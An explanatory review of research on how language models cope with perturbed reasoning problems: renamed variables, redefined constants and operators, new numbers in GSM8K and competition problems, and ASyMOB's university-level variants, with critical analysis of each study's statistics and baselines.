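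The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the difficulty of each original problem and its kernel rewrite without knowing which was which. It rated 537 pairs as equally difficult, 487 rewrites as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy was 21.5% on the originals and 18.1% on the rewrites. This 3.4-point drop is about a third of the drop on the full set. Renaming variables lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 points on the same problems. Kernel rewrites still lowered accuracy more than renaming did, and 17 of the 18 models did worse on them, but most of the gap between the two disappeared. The split is approximate because a language model judged the difficulty.

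Some of the rewrites are also faulty. Hao and colleagues print four that o3 failed after solving the original, and three of these have flaws in the question itself. In one original, the series are u = 1 + x³/3! + x⁶/6! + …, v = x + x⁴/4! + … and w = x²/2! + x⁵/5! + …, and the task is to prove that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and the value to be proved from 1 to 8. The expression equals 8 at x = 0 but about 8.008 at x = 1, so the statement to be proved is false.

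Another rewrite moves a problem about a curve and a perpendicular line into higher dimensions. It refers to "the hyperplane" through a given point perpendicular to another, although in three or more dimensions infinitely many hyperplanes fit that description. The third original problem asks for the length of a curve, while its rewrite asks for the length of "the segment whose end-points are" two points on a curve. o3 gave the straight-line distance, which is what those words normally mean, and the study counts this as a failure to keep to the plan.

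Models are more likely to fail questions that are faulty, so finding three faulty questions among four failures is weak evidence about the error rate in the whole set. But the panel of o3 judges had accepted all three questions, which o3 itself then failed.

The drop in scores under kernel rewrites is repeatable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost between 20 and 26 points in each of its three runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23.7 points, failing 24 problems it had solved before the rewrite and solving 6 it had failed. But we can't tell from repeated runs how much of the drop comes from failing to transfer a plan and how much from questions that are harder or broken.

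### New values for old constants

None of these renames required the solver to override a name's usual meaning. "Surfacearea" is an odd label for a volume, but once the problem defines it, the algebra is unchanged. But if a problem redefines π as 500, using the usual value leads to a wrong answer.

An early test of this kind appears in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. Every model family beat chance at its smallest size, but more than half did no better than chance at their largest. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar test in Python. After a line of code swapped the functions "len" and "print", models were more likely to continue with the usual, now incorrect, code than with the correct code.

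*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave new values to 15 constants and a range of units, for example by defining a minute as 100 seconds. It tested 19 models and counted "anchored" answers, which would have been right before the redefinition. The easiest questions asked for a constant's first digit, and slightly harder ones for a simple calculation, such as π times 3. When constants took negative values, the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, gave no anchored answers to either kind. On questions that needed several steps, it gave anchored answers 27% of the time, rising to 53% when a constant took the value of a very different one, such as when π was given the value of Planck's constant. On those same questions, Mistral Large gave anchored answers 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. Stringli and colleagues take this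 as a sign that more capable models rely more heavily on prior knowledge.

The harder questions can be read another way. One asks for the Earth's surface area after π is given a new value. Redefining π doesn't change the Earth's size, so a solver could reasonably give the real figure. Another asks for the diagonal of a square after the square root of 2 is redefined as −2, which would make the length negative. Larger models are more likely to have learned the real answer and to treat the question as one about the world. There are also only 15 constants, so each answer changes a score by nearly 7 percentage points. The easy questions are better evidence because they are plainly about the symbol's value, and on those the strongest models mostly followed the redefinition when given a plain new value.

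### New meanings for operators and functions

Such doubts apply less to operators and functions, because a researcher can state exactly what each one does. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tested five models on translating questions about tables into a small formal language with ten functions. The models got between 87% and 99% of translations right when the functions had neutral names, f0 to f9, and the models were given a simple example of each function needed.

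The researchers then gave the functions misleading names. When the function that returns the top k items was called "bottom_k" and the others had similarly false names, accuracy fell by between 0.6 points (Llama 3.1) and 28 points (Mistral Large). When each function had a name that suited another function in the language, accuracy fell by 6 to 22 points. Accuracy fell much further without the simple examples, when models had to work out each function's meaning from longer translations. GPT-4o fell from 81% with neutral names to 53% and 44% with the two kinds of false name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91% to 57% and 54%.

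In the extra mistakes, models wrote the usual name for the operation they wanted instead of the name in the examples. Xu and Wang infer that the models' reasoning stayed sound and that the misleading names mostly disrupted the writing of the answer. That would help explain why misleading names did so little harm in the Putnam problems. A variable in those problems only labels a quantity, whereas in this language the model has to pick a function by what it does and then write a word that normally means something else.

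*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares overriding a familiar symbol's meaning with learning an unfamiliar symbol. The researchers gave models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what every symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that + subtracted and < meant "greater than". Another version replaced the familiar symbols with rare characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which the rules defined to mean the same things, so the programs behaved as before.

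| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with written working | 78% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

For every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro, exchanged symbols hurt performance far more than unfamiliar ones. Most models scored close to 100% when matching a rule to its description, so they could read the rules. Writing out the working helped weaker models a great deal with the usual symbols, but they still failed almost completely when the symbols were exchanged. Scores also depended on how the rules were presented. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, scored 71% with exchanged symbols in one formal notation and 7% in another.

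Gemini, which was nearly unaffected on shorter programs, also lost accuracy on longer ones. On randomly generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with exchanged symbols.

### Why an old meaning is harder than a new name

An unfamiliar symbol gets its meaning only from the prompt. The model makes some mistakes in keeping track of the definition, but no earlier meaning competes with it. A familiar symbol such as + already has a meaning, which the model learned from an enormous number of training examples. When the symbol is redefined, that training makes the old answer more likely each time the symbol appears. If the model follows the new rule correctly in 98% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the time. This would explain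 why a strong model can handle exchanged symbols in a 20-line program and fail in a long one.

Models can adopt a new definition quite easily when they need it for only a single step. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a prompt redefined "letter" to mean "mouse", and the model then had to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. Keeping to new definitions is harder in longer work. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), models wrote in a newly defined language, and their errors included confusing operators and losing the links between words and their new meanings.

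Recent commercial models still sometimes make mistakes on short problems when symbols are redefined. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 trick questions about logic and circuits, seven of which redefined an operator or component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got six of the seven right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. In one of the seven, AB meant "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B", and the task was to simplify AB + A′B, where + means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. Claude applied that definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning.

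Claude's mistake was on a question stating that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues marked this wrong because, in their view, the prompt should take priority. But a user who writes this may have made a mistake, and an engineer would probably want to hear about it. The test would be fairer if the prompt made the redefinition explicit.

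## What happens when only the numbers change?

When only the numbers in a problem change, a model's accuracy may fall because it remembered the original problem, because the new arithmetic is harder, or by chance. Researchers have argued over these explanations since October 2024, when Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly from Apple, published GSM-Symbolic.

The study tested 25 models on 100 original GSM8K problems and on 50 new sets, each containing one variant of every original. The prompt included eight solved examples. For 22 of the models, the average score across the 50 sets was lower than the score on the originals, and the median change was a fall of 5.9 percentage points. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The strongest models' scores changed less. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants.

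The researchers also made sets with only new names (of people, places, foods and currencies) and sets with only new numbers. With new names, a model's score on the originals was usually near the middle of its scores on the new sets. Similarly, renaming variables in contest problems lowered accuracy only slightly. With new numbers, scores were lower and varied more, and changing both names and numbers lowered them further.

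### From lower scores to a lack of reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument that the models match patterns instead of reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A variant needs the same reasoning steps as its original.
2. A solver that really reasons will therefore do equally well on the originals and on every set of variants.
3. Models do worse on the variants, and their scores vary from set to set.
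4. So the models are not really reasoning.
5. The likeliest explanation is that they match each question to similar ones in their training data, which may include the originals.

Changing the numbers in a problem limits how much of a model's accuracy memorisation can explain. Google's Gemma2-9B solved 79% of the variants, and it can hardly have memorised the answers, because the researchers had only just generated the problems. It may have memorised methods, and Mirzadeh and colleagues say that models can match abstract reasoning steps as well as words. But schoolchildren also apply familiar methods to new numbers, so accuracy alone can't separate this kind of matching from reasoning.

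The researchers also cite results on longer problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the bill $24. The longest version also takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces the bill to $18. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% on the basic variants to 41.8% on the longest ones.

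More steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose the basic phone problem takes four steps and the longest takes nine. If the model makes mistakes at a constant rate per step, a score of 79.1% on four-step problems implies about 59% on nine-step ones. The actual score was lower, so the added clauses seem to have been harder than the average step, as conditional discounts might be for a person. The reasoning model o1-preview did not decline, scoring 92.7% on the basic variants and 94.0% on the longest.

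### Why scores varied from set to set

The best and worst scores among the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it noteworthy that scores varied at all, since the reasoning steps stayed the same. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that this much variation is normal.

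Simple arithmetic supports them. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points. Across 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 4.5 standard errors, or 16 points. The 3.6 is an upper limit, because templates that the model always or never solves add no variation. The actual standard deviations were 3.0 points for Gemma2-9B and 3.4 for Phi-3.5-mini, which imply gaps of about 13 and 15 points. The reported gaps are therefore about what one would expect from 50 sets.

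In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a real reasoner should not behave like a weighted coin, whose results vary by chance. They give the example of a student who can solve every primary-school problem but no secondary-school ones, and so always scores 50% on a test with ten of each. Likewise, a model should solve either every version of a question or none, depending on whether it understands the question. Gemma2-9B did not behave like this even when only the names changed.

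The spread in Gemma2-9B's scores suggests that if the model solves one variant of a template, it has about an 11% chance of failing another. A standard deviation of 3.0 points implies that p(1 − p), where p is the chance of solving a variant of a given template, averages about 0.089. Dividing this by the average accuracy of 0.791 gives 11%.

Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two tasks, turning the text into a series of operations and carrying them out. They regard only the first as reasoning. In their test of plain addition, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B-Instruct became less accurate as the numbers got longer, so a model could choose all the right operations and still get a variant wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people make such slips too, but believe these are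 very rare on school problems, especially when people can write down their working.

### Was the fall larger than chance?

A model can be inconsistent without doing worse on new numbers. To show that accuracy really fell, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on 50 sets of variants. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the sets, that average has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or about 0.5 points, so the fall of 5.9 points looks very large, at about 12 standard errors.

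But the 88.0% comes from a single set of 100 questions, so it is also subject to chance. A single set's score has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which makes the drop about 1.7 standard deviations. A difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Adding more variants would barely reduce this uncertainty, because there is still only one set of originals.

Using a test that allows for chance in both scores, Ivanova and colleagues found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but say extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

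Two of the four significant results may be reporting errors. GSM-Symbolic reports identical variant scores and standard deviations for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B (both scored 25.6%), and again for the two versions of Llama3-8B (both scored 74.6%). Yet the base and tuned versions scored very differently on the original questions (50% and 33% for Gemma, 61% and 74% for Llama). If the variant scores belong to the tuned versions, the base Gemma's apparent fall of 24 points and the base Llama's apparent rise of 14 points are not real. When Długosz and colleagues reran the test, the base Gemma fell by only 0.3 points, and the base Llama fell by 7.6 points instead of rising.

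The test that Ivanova and colleagues used is also cautious, because it doesn't take into account that each variant has a matching original. Gemma2-9B's fall of 7.9 points is not significant under this test, although it is 2.6 times the standard deviation of the model's scores on single sets. When they tested models from seven families together, one from each, they found weak evidence of a general fall. The p-value was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest, with significance set at below 0.05.

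Długosz and colleagues found significant falls in eight of 20 open models, but only Phi-2's, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant under a stricter threshold that accounted for running 20 tests. However, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the median fall was 5.8 points, almost the same as in the original study. Individual scores differed much more between the two studies, by up to 27 points, perhaps because the models had been updated or the prompts differed slightly.

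The lack of significance doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same, because 100 originals are too few to measure a 5-point fall reliably in any one model. The agreement among models doesn't prove that accuracy fell either, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those problems happened to be slightly easier than other versions of the same templates, nearly every model would score lower on the variants. More templates would help, and GSM8K has more than 1,200 other test problems to make them from.

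The question may matter less for newer models. All 20 retested models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points in Kutakh's 2026 test.

### Did the variants have harder arithmetic?

The original problems may well have been slightly easier, because their numbers were smaller. In the original version of the problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues use as their main example, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube contains 14 balls. The template made from this problem sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of balls between 85 and 200, so it cannot generate the original.

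Ivanova and colleagues used their addition results to estimate how often a model would do all three calculations in this problem correctly. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. This template also may not represent the other 99.

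Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the numbers stayed within a range that models handle well. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's written working and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical problem needs three equations, the model would get all three right on 96.7% of the originals and 95.0% of the variants. Arithmetic mistakes would then explain just under 2 points of the model's 7.9-point fall. But this check misses equations that are arithmetically correct but use the wrong number.

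Długosz and colleagues measured the effect of number size across all the templates. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its integers, so making one number ten times as large adds one unit. The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1. A variant with 60, 40, 50 and 300 scores 7.6. Of the eight models whose accuracy had fallen significantly, four were significantly less accurate on questions with larger numbers. For Phi-2, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76. An increase of 2.4 units, as in the toy problem, would reduce an 80% chance of success to about 67%.

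When the researchers accounted for number size, four of the drops in performance shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but they did not disappear. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 would mean the model did equally well on variants and originals, and lower values mean it did worse on the variants.

| Model | Odds ratio before allowing for number size | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|
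| Gemma-2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |

For Gemma-2B, the estimate barely changed, and the result stopped being statistically significant mainly because it had been close to the threshold. Larger numbers probably explain part of the fall, and how much they explain varies by model.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. Długosz and colleagues retested the eight models with four new formats for the solved examples in the prompt. For five of the models, the drop in accuracy from the originals to the variants was not significant with any of the new formats. With the usual examples, Gemma2-9B scored 69.0% on the originals and 61.1% on the variants. With examples that listed the known quantities before solving the problem, it scored 72.0% and 71.2%, respectively. The numbers in the problems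 were the same in both tests, so the model could solve many of the variants it had failed with the usual examples.

The researchers attribute Gemma2-9B's drop under the usual format to patterns learned in training, since they found no other explanation. They suggest that Phi-2's problem was arithmetic, because its drop persisted when the examples were in ordinary language but disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run.

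### An extra clause

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse on these problems, so chance doesn't explain the drops, though ambiguity in the clauses may. In the 2026 rerun, accuracy across all the new clauses fell about as much as in the original study, but it fell by only 0 to 2 points when the clause was clearly irrelevant. The kiwi clause seems a fair test, since a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, but without the full set of original clauses nobody can tell how many were equally clear.

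### Numeric remapping and its missing baseline

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Malia Barker and colleagues produced numeric variants of problems without handwritten templates. Their system has a language model write a problem as a formula, then checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model proposes new numbers and lists the words to replace, and ordinary code makes the replacements and calculates the new answer.

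For example, in the original problem Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the variant, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36. The variant's numbers are no larger than the originals, which avoids one of the main objections to GSM-Symbolic.

The researchers first tested three open models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and on two sets of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith. OpenAI's GPT-OSS did best, so they made variants only of the problems it had solved. It had solved 1,885 GSM8K problems, and 732 of these had a variant that passed an automatic audit. All three models then answered the same variants.

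| Model | GSM8K originals | GSM8K variants | Reported drop | MAWPS variants | MultiArith variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The reported drops are much larger than the differences between the two GSM8K columns because Barker and colleagues measured every drop from 100%. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, which had solved all the chosen problems. Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 chosen problems. If the 732 audited problems were typical of the 1,885, at least 14 points of Gemma's reported 25.8-point drop existed before any numbers changed.

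The published figures also set a lower limit on how many of the chosen problems Gemma solved in their original form. Even if Gemma solved all 115 originals that GPT-OSS failed, it still solved 1,512 of the chosen problems, or 80%. Gemma's true fall would then be between 6 and 12 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives a fall of 1 to 7 points, instead of 19.4.

GPT-OSS has the right baseline, but it would probably also lose some points on a repeat run of the unchanged problems. Its average success rate is 94.25%, so it should lose at most 5.75% of its solved problems on average, and less if some problems are harder for it than others. If the 732 problems were typical, as assumed before, this leaves at least 6 points of its 12.2-point drop unexplained. This remaining drop is the study's best evidence that new numbers reduce accuracy.

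However, the 732 problems may not be typical. The audit rejected variants that still contained an old number, and an old number is more likely to remain when a problem mentions the same quantity several times. If the problems that passed were simpler, the models probably solved more of the originals than these calculations assume, and the true falls in accuracy would be larger.

The MAWPS results also suggest that the comparison is uneven. DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 92% of the chosen MAWPS originals but 96.6% of the variants. The audit may have kept easier problems, or the model may have lost marks on the originals for another reason. Barker and colleagues say that some models wrote answers that were cut off or hard for their software to read. On average, all three models also spent less than half as long on a GSM8K variant as on an original. GPT-OSS averaged 8 seconds per variant and 26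 per original.

The audit was automatic, so some faulty variants may remain, which would lower every model's score. All three models have already answered the original problems behind the 732 variants, so the researchers could settle the baseline question by reporting each model's score on those problems.

### New numbers in competition problems

Accuracy can fall further on harder problems. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) makes numeric variants of problems from three American competitions, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is four diamonds with a total area of 8. The paper replaces each 1 with a number a, so the area becomes 8a². A model that has memorized the answer 8 will fail when a is 3, because the area is then 72.

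Each problem had up to five variants, and the researchers worked out the general answers by hand. They recommend a "strict" score, the share of problems that a model solves in every variant. Their "loose" score is the average accuracy on the variants. The table shows the results on AMC 2023 for some of the models.

| Model | Originals | Variants, loose score | Variants, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
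| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| Light-R1-7B | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

The study's headline result is that the 7-billion-parameter models' strict scores were on average 47.9% lower than their scores on the originals, in relative terms (a drop from 50% to 25% would count as 50%). But the strict score requires up to five right answers, while the original score requires only one. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would score 80% on the originals and 0.8⁵, or 33%, on the strict measure, even if the new numbers made the problems no harder.

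The loose score is a fairer comparison. For the same six models, it was on average 15% (about 8 percentage points) lower than the original score. Light-R1 and Skywork lost less than 3 points each, well within the uncertainty of their original scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, solved all the original problems and still scored 96.4% on the strict measure.

Yao and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results such as right answers, encourages models to rely on particular numbers. The table gives little support for this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model before reinforcement learning, lost 14 points on the loose score, while the five trained models of the same size lost between 2 and 11. Any dependence on the original numbers may have come from training before reinforcement learning.

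*VeRA* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with 16 models and five attempts at each problem. The researchers changed the numbers in problems from four benchmarks, and experts checked every item from the competition sets. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points on AIME 2025 and by about twice as much on AIME 2024, but it did not fall on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME.

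This pattern suggests that models had seen the AIME problems in training. The 2024 problems had been public longer, so copies had more time to enter training data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a method for training models, cites evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. If new numbers made hard problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on Beyond-AIME too.

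The weak point is the small number of problems. Each year's AIME has 30, so 7 points is about two problems, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that two runs of the same model can differ by up to 15 points. Averaging over 16 models and five attempts removes most of this variation between runs, but all the models still answer the same problems. If the new numbers happened to make a few problems harder, every model's score would fall.

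To address this, *VeRA* had other language models create the variants. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025 with variants by Gemini 3 Pro, and by 15.1 and 6.3 with variants by Claude Opus 4.6. An unlucky choice of numbers would probably not produce the same pattern each time, so familiarity with the originals is the better explanation. If so, the score with new numbers is a better estimate of a model's ability, and the original AIME 2024 score is too high by roughly 13 to 15 points on average.

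## How do models cope with added parameters and equivalent forms in university mathematics?

When researchers added letters, numbers or redundant expressions to university-level formulas, the strongest models tested lost nearly a fifth of their accuracy, and the others lost between 37% and 76%. Familiarity with the original problems probably explains much of the drop on AIME 2024. The cause is less clear for the university problems, because the additions also make many of them harder.

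Most of the evidence comes from ASyMOB, which Shalyt and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its 100 seed problems comprise 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 problems on hypergeometric functions, a broad family defined by power series. The researchers took some seeds from university and olympiad benchmarks, wrote others, and corrected mistakes they found. In one benchmark, an answer that integrated x⁷ as x⁸/7 instead of x⁸/8 had received full marks. None of the seeds is a word problem, so a model can't fail by misreading a story, as it can in GSM-Symbolic.

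### One limit and its variants

One seed problem is to find the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0. For small x, the expression in brackets is about 1 + x²/12, so the limit is e^(1/4), or about 1.28. The researchers added the letters A, B and C so that setting all three to 1 gives the seed problem again.

| Change | Find the limit of | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
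| Three letters | A · (2 tan(Bx/2) / (Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A·e^(C/4) |
| A 1 in place of every letter | 1 · (2 tan(1·x/2) / (1·x))^(1·3/(1·x)²) | e^(1/4) |
| Three two-digit numbers | 17 · (2 tan(91x/2) / (91x))^(57·3/(91x)²) | 17e^(57/4) |
| One six-digit number | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(838310·3/x²) | e^(838310/4) |
| One easy equivalent form | (2 tan(x/2) / x)^((sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))·3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| One hard equivalent form | sinh(ln(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax) · (2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |

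The answer does not depend on B because Bx approaches 0 whenever x does. In the last row, the logarithm is the inverse of sinh, so the fraction equals 1.

The program that generated the variants chose from ten expressions equal to 1, an easy and a hard one from each of five areas: trigonometry, hyperbolic functions, logarithms, complex exponentials and infinite series. The easy series relies on ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and the hard one on the fact that the sum of 1/N² over all positive whole numbers N is π²/6. Shalyt and colleagues accept that the resulting problems can look unlike any exam question, but argue that similarly complicated expressions arise in the middle of long derivations, where a solver has to simplify them before continuing.

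For a seed with three letters, the program can put one of five easy expressions in any of three places, which gives 15 variants, or fill all three places with different ones, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The hard expressions give another 75, for a total of 150 equivalent-form variants. The same seed has 7 variants that contain letters, 1 with only 1s, 40 with numbers of one to ten digits, and 100 with random two- or three-digit numbers. Across the whole benchmark, 19,330 of the 35,368 problems are equivalent forms, so they count for 55% of a model's total score.

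### Checking a formula

Equal formulas can look very different. For one seed, the reference answer is ½√x, while Mathematica gives the equivalent e^(½(ln x − 2 ln 2)). ASyMOB's software extracts the model's final formula and converts it into a form that SymPy can manipulate. When the conversion fails, as it did about 9% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the formula. Gemini receives only the final formula and doesn't check whether it is correct.

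SymPy then subtracts the reference from the answer and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For an indefinite integral, the difference may be any constant. For example, sin²x and −cos²x differ by 1, and both are correct integrals of 2 sin x cos x. Because SymPy sometimes misses an equality, the software also compares the two formulas at five random points. At x = 9, for instance, both versions of ½√x equal 1.5. The values must agree to within 0.002% at every point or, for an indefinite integral, differ by the same constant at every point. An answer needs to pass only one of the two checks. A wrong formula is unlikely to match at five random points, so the method should rarely accept a wrong answer.

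The method's weakness is that it can't process some answers. About 4% of the extracted answers could not be converted into valid formulas, and SymPy could not test 2.4% of the rest. The researchers left both groups out of the scores. They note that answers that can't be converted are usually broken or irrelevant, so leaving them out makes the model look slightly better than it was. Tests can fail on very large numbers such as e^(838310/4), which has about 91,000 digits.

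### Which changes hurt which models

The researchers gave 13 models one attempt at each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of them working without code and for SymPy alone.

| Solver | Seeds | Letters | Numbers, 1–10 digits | Random 2–3-digit numbers | Equivalent forms | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
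| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 39.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 17.6 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 57.8 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

The top three models kept about 82% of their seed accuracy across the whole set, while GPT-4.1 kept 62% and GPT-4o 42%. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that this may be a "regime shift", in which the best models are more robust than their seed scores would predict. The research project behind ASyMOB had earlier described it on its website, Ramanujan Machine, as a possible "phase transition" towards real mathematical understanding.

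The table suggests that o4-mini's advantage over GPT-4.1 lies mainly in handling equivalent forms, where it kept 83% of its seed accuracy and GPT-4.1 kept 49%. With added letters, GPT-4.1 did better, keeping 82% to o4-mini's 76%, and the two were level on numbers of one to ten digits. If the four kinds of change counted equally, their gap in resilience would shrink from 20 percentage points to 9. The top three models are all reasoning models, and their long working probably lets them simplify each inserted expression before starting on the problem.

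Training in formal proof did not have the same effect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 88.9% of a well-known set of proof problems, but it scored 46.3% on all of ASyMOB, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the general model it builds on.

Differences of a point or two mean little, because all the problems derive from 100 seeds. Shalyt and colleagues estimate a margin of error of 2.4 points for each total after grouping the variants by seed and allowing for the difficulty of each question, compared with about 0.5 points if every problem were independent. The top three are therefore effectively tied. This margin applies only to comparisons on these seeds, and a new set of 100 could shift the totals by more. The seed scores are less certain, with a margin of about 8 points for GPT-4.1's 79%. That model's fall of 30 points is much too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

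The reported drops also changed a great deal between versions of ASyMOB. An earlier version had 61 seeds and 17,092 problems, and reported drops of up to 70%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 93.4% of the seeds and 39.4% of the variants with letters in that version, compared with 94% and 78.8% in the final one. GPT-4.1's score on variants with letters rose from 18.4% to 64.7%, again with almost no change on the seeds. New seeds alone seem unlikely to explain this, so the researchers may have changed how they collected or marked the answers. The language model that translates difficult formulas was used 18.5% of the time in the earlier version, about twice as often as in the final one.

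### Letters against numbers

Some models scored higher with letters and others with numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 69.7% with letters and 64.1% with numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 had a similar gap. o4-mini did better with numbers, scoring 78.1% compared with 71.8% for letters. GPT-4.1 did equally well on both.

The averages combine results for numbers of different lengths. When Shalyt and colleagues compared letters with one-digit numbers, which take up the same space, the letters were harder. Longer numbers must therefore have lowered the averages of models like DeepSeek-V3.

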